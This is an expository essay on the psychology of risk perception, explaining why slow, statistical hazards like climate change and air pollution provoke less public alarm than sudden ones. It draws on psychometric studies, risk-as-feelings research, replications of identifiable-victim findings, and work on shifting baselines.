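# Why slow, statistical hazards fail to trigger public alarm

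## The hazards in question and what counts as alarm

The psychology of risk perception studies how people judge dangers and why their judgments differ from those of specialists. Some hazards worry specialists much more than they worry most other people, and climate change is the standard example. In 2006, the psychologist Elke Weber observed in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* that citizens and government officials, with some notable exceptions, were less concerned about global warming than climate scientists were. Some of the scientists had gone well outside their usual work to raise the alarm, testifying to Congress and writing for the popular press.

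Weber explained the gap with three claims. The first is that feelings, especially unpleasant ones, drive protective action. People who are afraid leave or change something until the fear subsides, while people who only work out that a danger exists may well do neither. The second is that living through bad outcomes is more effective at making people feel at risk than reading statistics about them. Part of her evidence comes from experiments in which people learned the odds of a gamble by drawing cards from a deck. The third is that the strength of the feeling has little to do with how probable or how large the harm is, and depends instead on other features of the situation, such as a lack of control, for reasons Weber traces to human evolution. She therefore predicted that, without some intervention, global warming would fail to frighten people, and that they would give it too little attention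 and money as a result.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. The third claim, that feelings match real danger poorly, could be true even if those feelings have little effect on what a government does about power stations. The psychology would then be correct but explain little of the government's response.

### Slow hazards and statistical hazards

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a reactor, a virus, or a flight of stairs. Risk, in the technical sense, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a chemical plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, its risk is ten expected deaths a year. A road on which ten people die every year, one crash at a time, carries the same risk, though few people would feel the same about the two.

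A slow hazard causes harm that builds up gradually or is spread over many years, with no single moment of disaster. People know a statistical hazard mainly through rates, models and probabilities, and usually cannot identify its individual victims. Ordinary air pollution is both. It shortens lives over decades, and doctors cannot tell which of a city's heart attacks would have happened without it.

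But air pollution also shows that a hazard can be slow or statistical without being both. The London smog of December 1952 lasted only five days and killed thousands of people, yet the size of the toll became clear only when the death count was compared with that of a normal period. Coal dust harms a miner slowly, over thirty years of breathing it, but the scarred lungs leave little doubt about who the victim is. Climate change is mostly both slow and statistical, so when people stay calm about it, it is hard to tell which property is responsible.

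A hazard can be slow in that its harm is delayed or in that it kills people one at a time, and psychologists have measured these two features separately. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated a well-known 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The participants rated 30 activities and technologies on seven-point scales. One scale ran from risks that kill or injure immediately to risks that do so later. Another ran from "chronic" risks, which kill people one at a time, to "catastrophic" ones, which kill large numbers at once. Skiing, which kills immediately and one person at a time, scored low on both (2.1 for delay, 2.5 for catastrophe). Nuclear power scored 4.4 and 6.0. X-rays were the slowest item by both measures, with the highest score for delay (5.7) and the lowest for catastrophe (2.0).

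### Four things that go by the name of alarm

A complaint that the public is not alarmed about a risk may mean any of four things. People may not believe that the risk exists. They may believe in it but not worry, where worry means the unpleasant feeling of being at risk. They may worry when somebody raises the subject but still rank it low among the problems that matter most to them, which is called low salience. Or they may do nothing about it, neither changing their own conduct nor pressing anyone else to act. "Alarm" is most useful as a word for worry strong and widespread enough to move people to act or to demand action, since that is what the scientists in Weber's account found missing.

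Belief and worry can each occur without the other. Weber's example of worry without belief is a phobia, in which the sufferer knows that avoiding the feared thing is pointless but cannot stop. She regards global warming as the reverse case, in which people conclude through deliberate reasoning that the problem is serious but do not feel worried. Learning more about a hazard does not necessarily make people worry more. *Raising awareness of climate change causes?*, an analysis of survey answers from 46,221 people in 33 countries, presents evidence for what psychologists call risk normalization, in which people who are more exposed to a hazard, and more aware of it, play down the risk to cope.

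Salience differs from worry because it is measured by ranking problems against each other. If a war breaks out, climate change may drop down the list of national problems though people worry about it as much as before. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* describes open-ended surveys about hazardous industrial plants in which respondents showed no spontaneous concern for future generations, but people did show such concern in studies that asked about it directly. This difference matters for slow hazards because much of their harm falls on later generations, and a pollster could report either result as the public's view.

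The 2013 replication illustrates the gap between judging a risk high and wanting something done about it. The participants who rated riskiness put handguns first of the 30 items. Fox-Glassman and Weber also asked all participants how many times safer each item would have to become to be acceptable, and for handguns the average answer was about 1, meaning no safer than now. The same raters judged motor vehicles less risky but wanted them to be nearly 8 times safer. In 1978, the items people judged riskier were generally the ones they most wanted made safer (correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups). In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a sample. The handgun average is hard to interpret, though, because a wish for ten times more safety and a tolerance for ten times more risk cancel out. An average near 1 could therefore come from general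 contentment or from sharp disagreement.

People can tell a poll that they believe in climate change without being moved by it, and people who rank it low on a list of national problems may still worry about it.

### The psychometric paradigm

Weber's third claim rests on a research tradition that began with a question about technology in general: how safe is safe enough? In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to answer it from economic and accident records. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so the records would show what people accept. He concluded that the public tolerates about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefits. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, doubted his assumptions and in 1978 asked people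 directly. Their approach became known as the psychometric paradigm.

Respondents judge how risky each hazard on a list is. They then rate each one on characteristics such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill can avert the harm, how well science understands the risk, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction". The researchers average the ratings for each hazard and look at which characteristics go together. Hazards rated as voluntary, for example, also tend to be rated as controllable and well known. The researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical method, to replace the many overlapping ratings with a few underlying dimensions. The best-known result is a map in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which places 81 hazards on two factors derived from ratings of 15 characteristics.

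The first factor is dread, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, such as nuclear weapons fallout, reactor accidents and nerve gas. The second is unknown risk, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, delayed in their effects and poorly understood, such as DNA technology and many chemicals. Dread matters more, and Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier laypeople judged the hazard and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

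*Rating the Risks* (1979), by the same three psychologists, compared experts' and laypeople's risk ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths for 25 activities. The experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that they apparently took "risk" to mean yearly fatalities. Laypeople's ratings followed them only moderately. In two of the three lay groups, ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's guesses at the death toll in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk ratings almost perfectly. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first of 30 items for risk, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

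X-rays showed the opposite pattern and are the more informative case for slow hazards. Experts ranked them seventh, while the three lay groups ranked them between seventeenth and twenty-fourth. The factor structure from 2013 suggests why. A hazard that kills people one at a time scores low on dread. Delay belongs almost entirely to the unknown factor and adds nothing to dread, and in the 2013 data a higher score for unknown risk went with a lower judgment of riskiness. Both factors would therefore lower the perceived risk of a hazard that kills late and one person at a time. This evidence is only tentative, because the sample was small and participants rated 30 familiar activities that did not include climate change. Smoking, on the same list, is a counterexample. It kills late and one person at a time, and the raters recognized this, but the lay groups of the 1970s still ranked it third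 or fourth, close to the experts' second.

The map has held up well as a description of how people rate hazards on average, but it is weaker as an account of how an individual judges risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber found nearly the same order of perceived risks after 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83), and again found two factors, which accounted for 84% of the variation in the ratings. In data that Slovic and colleagues report, average dread and average perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 across 30 hazards. When they compared individuals' ratings of each hazard separately, the correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged 0.19. Dread therefore helps explain why the public fears reactors more than bicycles, but it explains much less of why one person fears reactors more than another does.

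Respondents can also rate only the characteristics that a researcher included. None of the nine scales in the original study covered whether anyone intends the harm. Yet when other psychologists let people group hazards by overall similarity, homicide ended up beside war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the standard scales were very different from theirs. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected more broadly that the approach ignores the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears.

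Climate change was not among the hazards on the map. Weber placed it there by argument, without ratings, and her argument depends on how people picture it. If they think of a gradual shift in average temperature and rainfall, or in how often hurricanes come, it seems familiar because everyone knows what warm weather and storms are. It also seems controllable, at least in principle, since a person can "move from Miami to Vancouver" when Florida gets too hot. Weber grants that some of this control may be an illusion, but dread depends on the feeling of control. Pictured this way, climate change scores low on both factors. In her view, only the thought of rapid, catastrophic change, or of worldwide hardship for later generations, could produce a visceral reaction.

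That leaves the prediction less firm than it first appears. The characteristics that make up dread include global catastrophe, danger to future generations, and difficulty in reducing the risk. Someone who accepted the scientists' description and filled in the rating scales accordingly might put climate change near the nuclear hazards. The map predicts calm only if most people think of climate change as gradual, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

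### How much worry would be right

Saying that the public underreacts means comparing its reaction with some standard. Weber writes of "less concern than advisable" and an "arguably less than optimal" use of resources, and her standard is the judgment of climate scientists. That is a good standard for beliefs about whether the planet is warming. It is less clear why climatologists should be the authority on how much people ought to worry, or on what a country should give up to prevent a given amount of harm.

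Researchers in this field have more often used expert assessments to fault the public for too much alarm rather than too little. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote that one of the most perplexing problems in risk analysis is why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern. Many observers in the early 1980s argued that the public's pursuit of a "zero-risk society" threatened the nation's political and economic stability. Slovic and colleagues did not treat every such disagreement as a mistake by laypeople. Laypeople's estimates of annual deaths were somewhat similar to the technical estimates, but their idea of "risk" was broader and included the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Laypeople may also know things that experts do not, or be more aware of how inconclusive the science is.

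Annual deaths are an especially poor standard for a slow hazard, because most of the harm from this year's emissions comes in later years. Probability times harm is a better standard, but someone must first decide how many future years to count and how heavily to weigh them, and no measurement settles that. On Weber's account, worry matters because it leads to protection, so people lose nothing by staying calm about a danger that their government already controls. In the original study, in 1978, half of all judgments were that an activity should be safer, compared with about a quarter in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the more likely reason is that many of the activities had become safer. A survey of Argentine farmers also led Weber to suspect that people can only worry so much. If so, the right amount of worry about one hazard depends on what else people have to worry about.

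Comparing worry about two hazards requires fewer assumptions than judging whether people worry too little about one. If two hazards carry about the same expected harm and people worry far more about one, something other than expected harm explains the difference, and a psychologist can look for it without deciding how much worry either deserves. Most of the experimental evidence on slow and statistical hazards has this form. Concluding that people worry too little also requires a judgment about what they owe to those who will live later, which the ratings can't provide.

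## Risk as a feeling, and hazards that evoke none

Weber's claim that feelings drive protective action goes back to *Risk as Feelings*, in which Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) objected to how most economists and psychologists explained risky choices at the time. On the usual account, a person estimates how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, combines the two, and acts on the result. Emotions count only as predicted outcomes, such as the regret a gambler expects to feel after losing. Loewenstein and colleagues wanted to add the fear or dread that people feel while deciding.

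### When feeling and calculation disagree

The risk-as-feelings hypothesis holds that people respond to a risk both by evaluating it and by reacting to it emotionally. Each response affects the other. Someone who concludes that a mole may be cancerous becomes frightened, and people who have just read sad newspaper stories give higher estimates of the danger from floods and disease. But the emotional reaction also depends on factors that matter little to the evaluation, such as how vividly a person can picture the harm and how soon it will come. The two responses can therefore differ, and when they do, the emotional one often determines what the person does.

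Some evidence on vividness comes from insurance. In one experiment, people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance against death from "all possible causes", although the second policy also covers terrorism. Of the two phrases, only "terrorist acts" brings a scene to mind. Flood insurance sells badly even with heavy subsidies, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that floods evoke only a faint mental image in most people.

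The evidence on immediacy comes mostly from short waits. One experimenter told volunteers that they would receive a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes, and the 12-minute group had a lower average heart rate than the other two. Another researcher offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class a week later. Nine agreed, and six of them backed out when the moment came, while none of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. These delays are far shorter than the decades over which the climate warms. If fear is already weaker when a harm is twelve minutes away, it may differ little between harms ten and fifty years away. In that case, the experiments are a reason to expect calm about distant harms in general, but they don't do much to explain why one distant harm worries people more than another.

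The claim that feelings determine action rests partly on studies of patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In one card game, two of the four decks paid well but occasionally produced losses large enough to make them bad bets overall. The patients understood the game and wanted to win, but they returned to the bad decks sooner after a loss than healthy players did, and often went bankrupt. Skin conductance measurements showed a stress reaction in healthy players just before they drew from a bad deck, but none in the patients. Knowing about the danger was apparently not enough to keep the patients away from the bad decks. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that the brain damage may have affected something other than fear. They also point out that fear would have cost the healthy players money if the risky decks had been the better ones.

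Their paper also includes a small new study, in which 115 students imagined discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, with five miles left to go and no other transport available. The students expected to be more worried than the average student at their university (3.71 against 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5) and more likely to get out and walk (2.93 against 2.39). Those who expected a bigger difference in worry also tended to expect a bigger difference in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.58. That fits the hypothesis, but the scenario was hypothetical, and students who think of themselves as more careful than other people might say they would be both more worried and more likely to get out.

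### Feeling as evidence about risk

Slovic and his collaborators proposed a closely related idea, the affect heuristic. Affect is the quick feeling of good or bad that a thing or an idea evokes, and people who use the heuristic treat that feeling as evidence. When someone is asked how dangerous pesticides are, she bases her answer on how she feels about them.

Much of the support for this idea comes from the way people judge risks and benefits together. In reality the two tend to rise together, because people tolerate a dangerous activity only if they get something out of it. But people tend to see riskier things as less beneficial, so a technology they dislike seems both dangerous and useless. Finucane and colleagues (2000) showed in an experiment that changing one judgment changes the other. Telling people that a technology was riskier made them think it less beneficial, and telling them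 that it was more beneficial made them think it less risky. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) reports two new studies that repeated the experiment with enough participants for a reliable test and a stricter analysis. They again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across three technologies.

This matters for slow hazards because people often like the things that cause them. If oil and gas make someone think of warm houses and holidays, the affect heuristic should lower her estimate of the harm they do.

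The affect heuristic and the risk-as-feelings hypothesis make different predictions about a nervous flyer. If he uses his fear as evidence, as the affect heuristic proposes, he will tell a researcher that flying is dangerous. On the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, he may sincerely say that flying is safer than driving, and still drive. *Risk Perception and Affect*, a 2006 article by Slovic and Peters, blurs the distinction by using "affect heuristic" to mean reliance on risk as feelings.

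If people judge climate change by their feelings and feel no alarm, they should rate the risk as low. But if their feelings have separated from their judgment, they could rate the risk as high and still do little about it. Weber's account of global warming describes the second case, so a survey in which most people call climate change a serious threat would not refute it.

### Emotional outcomes and probability

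Fear also seems to depend little on probability. In several experiments, researchers told volunteers how likely they were to receive an electric shock at the end of a countdown, and measured their heart rate and skin conductance while they waited. Arousal rose with the strength of the shock but not with its probability, although volunteers did react differently when the stated probability was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues take this to mean that fear may respond to the possibility of harm and hardly at all to its probability, perhaps because people picture the same shock whether its probability is 10% or 60%.

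Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, looked for the same insensitivity in what people would pay. Participants stated the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief but painful shock. When the chance of the bad outcome rose from 1% to 99%, the amount they would pay to avoid the loss rose from $1 to $18, while the amount for the shock rose only from $7 to $10. Avoiding the shock therefore went from being worth seven times as much as avoiding the loss to being worth about half as much. If people gave probabilities the same weight in both cases, this ratio should have stayed roughly constant.

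Similarly, people preferred an emotionally dull prize to an exciting one when they were certain to get their choice, but preferred the exciting one when they had only a small chance of getting it.

Later tests have given this result less support. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the choice between prizes across many samples and settings, and found a very small difference in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. *A shocking experiment* (2007) is more relevant to hazards, because its participants chose between lotteries in which they could receive real electric shocks. The weights they gave to probabilities were similar to those in earlier studies of monetary losses.

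However, Makani (2024) counts Pachur (2014) among several studies in which people chose less well when the outcomes were emotional. Pachur (2014) compared emotional and unemotional choices made by the same people. As Makani describes the method, Swiss university students read about medicines with side effects such as memory loss and diarrhoea, and said how much they would pay to avoid each one. These amounts allowed each student's choices about medicines to be compared with their choices about equivalent sums of money.

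The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether strong feelings make people's choices insensitive to probability. There is stronger evidence that bodily arousal hardly changes with probability. If fear responds to the mere possibility of harm, a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe could frighten people almost as much as a one-in-ten catastrophe, once they have pictured it. The finding also suggests that someone who isn't worried will stay that way when scientists raise their estimate from 10% to 20%, because the new number gives her nothing new to picture.

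### Large numbers and single victims

The number of victims may matter as little to people's feelings as the probability does. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes a study in which three groups said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups offered $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. According to the essay, people imagine one exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a price on how that makes them feel. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing by calculation, which gives more weight to larger quantities, from valuing by feeling, which is relatively insensitive to quantity.

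Slovic uses the term psychic numbing for the stronger claim that people feel less, and become less willing to help, as the number of victims grows. In a related 1997 experiment, people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000, according to Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), who revisited it. This may be because it is hard to judge whether 4,500 lives is a large or small number, while a percentage has a scale from 0 to 100.

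The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports four experiments on the effect at a university in Pennsylvania. In one, 121 people each received five one-dollar bills for filling in a survey, then a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics about hunger in Africa. Others had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. People gave an average of $1.17 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about Rokia.

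Half the participants had first read a short explanation of the effect. This made them less generous to Rokia, who now received $1.36, and no more generous to the statistical victims. In another experiment, with 159 people, participants gave $2.38 when shown only Rokia, $1.14 when shown only the statistics, and $1.43 when shown both. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking analytically can reduce sympathy for an individual without increasing it for statistical victims.

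Sympathy is the least well supported part of that explanation. In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt, and the answers did not differ significantly between those who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics. Only about 30 people read each version of the letter, so the experiment could have missed a real difference in feeling, and chance could have had a large effect on the donations.

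Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) ran a larger replication, with hypothetical donations, and found no identifiable victim effect. They also reanalysed 41 results from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found a weak average correlation of 0.05. They found signs that studies without an effect had tended to stay unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the average to 0.002. The largest study in the set, with 12,802 participants, had found a correlation of 0.004.

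A related finding did not hold up either. In 2005 Kogut and Ritov reported that people would give most to a single sick child identified by name and picture. When 1,835 Americans answered similar questions, they offered about the same for one child as for eight, and about the same whether or not they saw names and pictures. The donations were again hypothetical, and many people offered the $5 maximum, which may have hidden some differences.

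The evidence therefore still supports insensitivity to numbers, but it mostly does not support the special power of a named victim as a general rule. *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* (2023), a review article, still includes identifiability among eight features that make people more willing to help, along with a high proportion of people saved. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) had earlier examined four possible causes of the effect and found consistent support for only one, the share of the endangered group that could be saved.

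These experiments provide limited evidence about attitudes to climate change. They measure what people will give to strangers, and a person can fear for herself without feeling sympathy for statistical victims. Showing an individual victim of a slow hazard may therefore do little to increase donations, and the studies don't establish how it would affect worry.

### From missing feelings to missing alarm

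Weber's explanation of public calm combines several of these ideas. In its strictest form it runs as follows:

1. People become alarmed about a hazard only if it evokes unpleasant feelings.
2. A hazard evokes such feelings only if it presents people with concrete, immediate cues.
3. Slow, statistical hazards do not present such cues.
4. Therefore slow, statistical hazards do not cause alarm.

The conclusion follows, but each premise is stronger than the evidence for it. Each is also stronger than anything Loewenstein and colleagues or Weber assert, because they write about what usually happens.

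#### Does alarm need feeling?

If alarm is a strong form of worry, and worry is a feeling, the first premise is true by definition. We need evidence for the claim that people will not protect themselves, or demand protection, unless they feel something, and the card game provides some. But people also fasten seatbelts out of habit, and a ministry can tighten a limit on air pollution because an official has compared costs with deaths.

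Feeling a risk is not enough to make people protect themselves, either. Loewenstein and colleagues cite suggestions that anxiety about breast cancer keeps some women from examining themselves, and frightening messages can make people avoid a subject altogether. Alempaki and co-authors tested fear more directly by reminding over 1,900 people of good or bad experiences before they took risks with money. The reminders had no systematic effect on how much risk people took, although people took more the better they felt. This is evidence that mood affects risk-taking, but not that fear in particular does.

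The usual defence of the premise is that the mind has two systems. In Weber's version, one is old, fast and automatic, and represents risk as a feeling. The other is slow, follows learned rules and handles statistics. The two normally work together, but the older one usually prevails when they disagree. Critics can fairly call this picture too crude, and some of the evidence against a strict division appears in its supporters' own work. In the risk-as-feelings account, thinking about a danger can itself produce fear. Small and colleagues mention an experiment in which keeping people's minds busy with another task reduced their distress over painful trade-offs, which suggests that some emotions need thought. In another study they describe, liberals who had time to reflect gave more help to AIDS patients whom they blamed for their illness, so deliberation can make people care more. The legal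 scholar Dan Kahan's survey evidence also fits poorly with the two-system picture, because people with better scientific and numerical skills were not more worried about climate change.

The hypothesis also risks circularity. If a researcher infers from people's inaction that their feelings prevailed, that inaction cannot also be evidence that feelings matter. Researchers can test the hypothesis only if they measure feelings separately.

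#### Where fear of invisible things comes from

A hazard's name can change how frightening it seems. Weber reports a 2004 study by Sinaceur and Heath in which reports about "mad cow disease" caused more fear than reports that used the scientific names bovine spongiform encephalopathy or Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. She argues that the label would make no difference if people responded only to outcomes and their probabilities. This draws the conclusion a little too quickly, because the names may also convey different information. A reader who has never heard of bovine spongiform encephalopathy may not realise that it has anything to do with her food, and the scientific terms are not exact synonyms, since the first is a disease of cattle and the second a disease of people. Even so, the example suggests that a cue can be concrete without being immediate, since "mad cow" evokes a picture even though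 any illness would come years later.

Radiation is a harder case for the second premise. People cannot see it, the cancers it causes appear years after exposure, and doctors usually cannot tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway. Nuclear accidents still score very high on dread, although by the strict argument radiation should frighten nobody. Loewenstein and colleagues open their paper by quoting a 1996 press claim that fear of Chernobyl had done more damage than the accident.

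Trace chemicals in food can have the same effect. In the United States, public alarm about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, and about cyanide in Chilean grapes pressured reluctant officials to act, although experts considered both risks inconsequential. People could not taste the Alar in an apple or identify anyone it had harmed.

People do not always fear hazards they cannot see. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, and Loewenstein and colleagues list it with global warming as a risk that people may fear too little to take the necessary precautions. Laypeople in the 1970s also ranked X-rays as much less risky than experts did. Radon, X-rays and reactor accidents all expose people to ionising radiation, and all can cause cancer after a long delay in unidentifiable victims. These shared properties therefore cannot explain why people dread one source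 and live calmly with another.

Part of the difference may lie in the associations people already have. In several studies, Slovic and his collaborators asked people what first came to mind when they thought of, for example, a nuclear waste repository, and then asked them to rate how good or bad each thought was. The ratings correlated strongly with people's willingness to accept a repository in their own state. This method partly addresses the charge of circularity, because it measures the feeling separately from the attitude. But it does not establish which came first, since a person who already opposes a repository for other reasons may produce unpleasant thoughts about it when asked.

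#### Can a slow hazard acquire an image?

If associations can substitute for immediate cues, the third premise becomes a claim about what a particular public pictures at a particular time. Weber observed in 2006 that even the term "global warming", which she considered more emotional than "climate change", had no especially frightening associations. Those associations could change while the speed of warming stayed the same. The public panics that Loewenstein and colleagues describe also do not require a sudden hazard. They begin with a few vivid cases and intense media coverage, grow as fear and estimates of the danger reinforce each other, and then collapse, typically without any sudden change in the underlying risk.

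A weaker version of the argument fits the evidence better. Slow, statistical hazards produce fewer frightening events than sudden ones, so they cause alarm mainly when people connect them with a frightening image from another source. This version is consistent with people fearing nuclear waste but staying calm about radon. Its prediction for climate change, like that of Slovic's map of hazards, depends on what people picture.

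## Gradual change and deaths spread over time

Slow hazards tend to lack frightening images, so it is hard to tell whether people stay calm because the hazard is slow or because they have no such image of it. A plane crash kills people faster than air pollution does, but it also leaves wreckage, a passenger list and several days of news. To isolate the effect of slowness, researchers have to compare equal numbers of deaths spread over different lengths of time, or show people the same gradual trend in different forms.

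### The same number of deaths, at once or over years

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, compare a hazard that threatens to kill 100 people at once with one that threatens to kill ten people a year for ten years. They write that people react much more strongly to concentrated hazards like the first, and that psychologists often call this a bias because the tolls are equal. Some of the explanations they review have little to do with timing itself. People may not know how many deaths diabetes or car accidents cause, or they may judge how common a danger is by the cases they remember from the news. Another explanation is that concentration itself is frightening, because for most of human history people lived in small groups that a single disaster could wipe out.

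Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, tested a version of that last idea. They proposed that people most fear losing about as many others as a typical social circle contains, meaning the family, friends and colleagues a person is regularly in contact with. These circles rarely exceed 100 to 200 people. If the proposal is right, fear should rise as a death toll approaches 100 and then level off.

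The nine experiments had between 30 and 254 participants each, mostly in Spain, Germany and the United States. In a typical one, participants read that an unknown disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated how afraid they would be from 0 to 10. Among 83 Spanish students, those who read about 100 deaths were 1.4 points more afraid than those who read about 10, but those who read about 1,000 were no more afraid than those who read about 100. The pattern was similar for poisonous fumes and earthquakes. Some of the samples were very small. The experiment on fumes had only 30 participants, and fear rose by 1.6 points between 10 and 100 deaths with a standard error of 1.11, which is weak evidence on its own. But the difference in fear between 100 and 1,000 deaths was close to zero in one experiment after another. Participants did notice the difference between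 the numbers, because they rated 1,000 as bigger than 100 and expected to be more upset about losing 1,000 euros than 100.

The evidence that fear levels off as death tolls rise is stronger than the evidence that the size of people's social circles explains it. When Galesic and Garcia-Retamero asked people how many deaths would make them maximally afraid, the median answer was 100, close to the sample's median social circle of 77, but people may have chosen 100 because it is a round number. People with larger circles did not reliably name larger tolls (the correlation was 0.11). People in small towns were not reliably more afraid, although 100 deaths there would be much more likely to include their friends. In the last experiment, German students showed the same pattern for a disease that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people somewhere in Germany, even though 100 deaths in a country of some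 80 million would fall outside almost everyone's social circle.

All the deaths in these experiments happen within a week, so the results bear on timing only indirectly. If people react to each year's toll separately, ten deaths a year should frighten them less than 100 at once. But 100 deaths a year for ten years should frighten a town about as much as 1,000 at once, because fear has already levelled off at 100. Spreading deaths out would then reduce fear only when it brings the yearly toll below about 100. This makes it hard to attribute calm about air pollution in a large city to the spread of deaths over time, because the yearly toll there may be far higher.

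### Are concentrated deaths really worse?

Bodemer and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to fear a disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over time. They use simulations to support their claim that the disaster shrinks the population for longer, because people who die young also leave no children.

A simple model population has 40 people, ten in each of four 20-year age groups. At each step, everyone moves up one group, the oldest group dies, and each young adult has one child. Without a disaster or disease, the population stays at 40. In one case, a disaster kills five young adults at step 1. In another, a disease kills one young adult at each of steps 1 to 5, so it also kills five people. The table gives the population at each step. It also includes a case that is not in the paper but follows from the same rules, in which the disaster strikes at step 3.

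| Step | Disease: one death at each of steps 1–5 | Disaster at step 1: five deaths | Disaster at step 3: five deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 35 | 40 |
| 2 | 37 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| 4 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 205 | 185 | 205 |

Both hazards reduce the population to 30, but the disaster at step 1 does so sooner. Adding up the people alive at each step gives 185 for the disaster and 205 for the disease. Bodemer and colleagues also found a lower total for the disaster in most of their larger simulations, including one based on the 2010 US population. The difference was largest when the victims were children or young adults. In a group of 160, it was small for older victims and sometimes reversed.

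The disaster at step 3 exposes a problem with the argument. It is as concentrated as the disaster at step 1, but it comes in the middle of the period in which the disease kills, and the totals are equal. The extra loss in the original comparison therefore comes from the deaths being earlier, not from their being simultaneous. The larger simulations also start both hazards at the same moment, so the concentrated deaths are always earlier on average. These results support preferring later deaths to earlier ones, but not fearing 100 deaths on one day more than 100 deaths over the ten years around it.

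One experiment suggests that people's preferences do not follow this logic. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, asked 101 American undergraduates to rate three ways in which 24 people could die: all this year, all two years from now, or eight in each of three years. Other versions used 600 deaths, or began 15 years in the future. Across the versions, 55% to 62% of the students rated the even spread best. Only 17% to 22% gave the highest rating to having all the deaths in the last year, which would let the victims live longest.

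This is closer to a direct test than either of the earlier papers, because it varies the timing of deaths while keeping the toll fixed. Most of the students thought that concentrated deaths were worse. But when Guyse and colleagues asked about lives saved instead of lives lost, between 57% and 60% again preferred an even spread. Fear of catastrophe cannot explain a preference for spreading out lives saved. The students may have liked evenness for its own sake, or thought it fairer to treat each year equally. They were also rating deaths that were certain to happen, with all three options side by side, and were not asked how worried they would be.

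People may also respond to a hazard's yearly rate and neglect how many years it will last. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 40% chance of flooding at least once in 50 years, because the chance of no flood in all that time is 0.99^50, or about 60%. *Probability or time*, a 2023 paper on risks that persist, describes an earlier study by Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered to pay the same amount for a protective measure, such as a deadbolt lock, whether it would last one year or five. Someone who ignores duration in this way will find ten deaths a year less alarming than 100 at once, even if she has no special fear of disasters, because she is comparing ten with 100.

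### When unusual weather becomes normal

A slow hazard can also go unnoticed because what people consider normal changes with it. Ecologists call this a shifting baseline. The term became known through a 1995 paper by the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly, who argued that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks of its youth as the natural state, and so underestimated how much had been lost. This can happen even if no one forgets, because the older people who remember the larger stocks retire and die.

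The baseline for weather seems to move much faster than that. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 2.18 billion Twitter posts by people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, the researchers counted the posts that mentioned weather and compared the temperature with that week's 1981–1990 average. Some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, and at different times of year, so the researchers could test whether people still commented on unusual temperatures they had experienced repeatedly in recent years.

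People posted more about cold weather when it was colder than the old average, but the extra posts disappeared in counties that had had such cold for more than five years in a row. Comments on unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though those estimates were less precise. From the cold-weather data, Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most.

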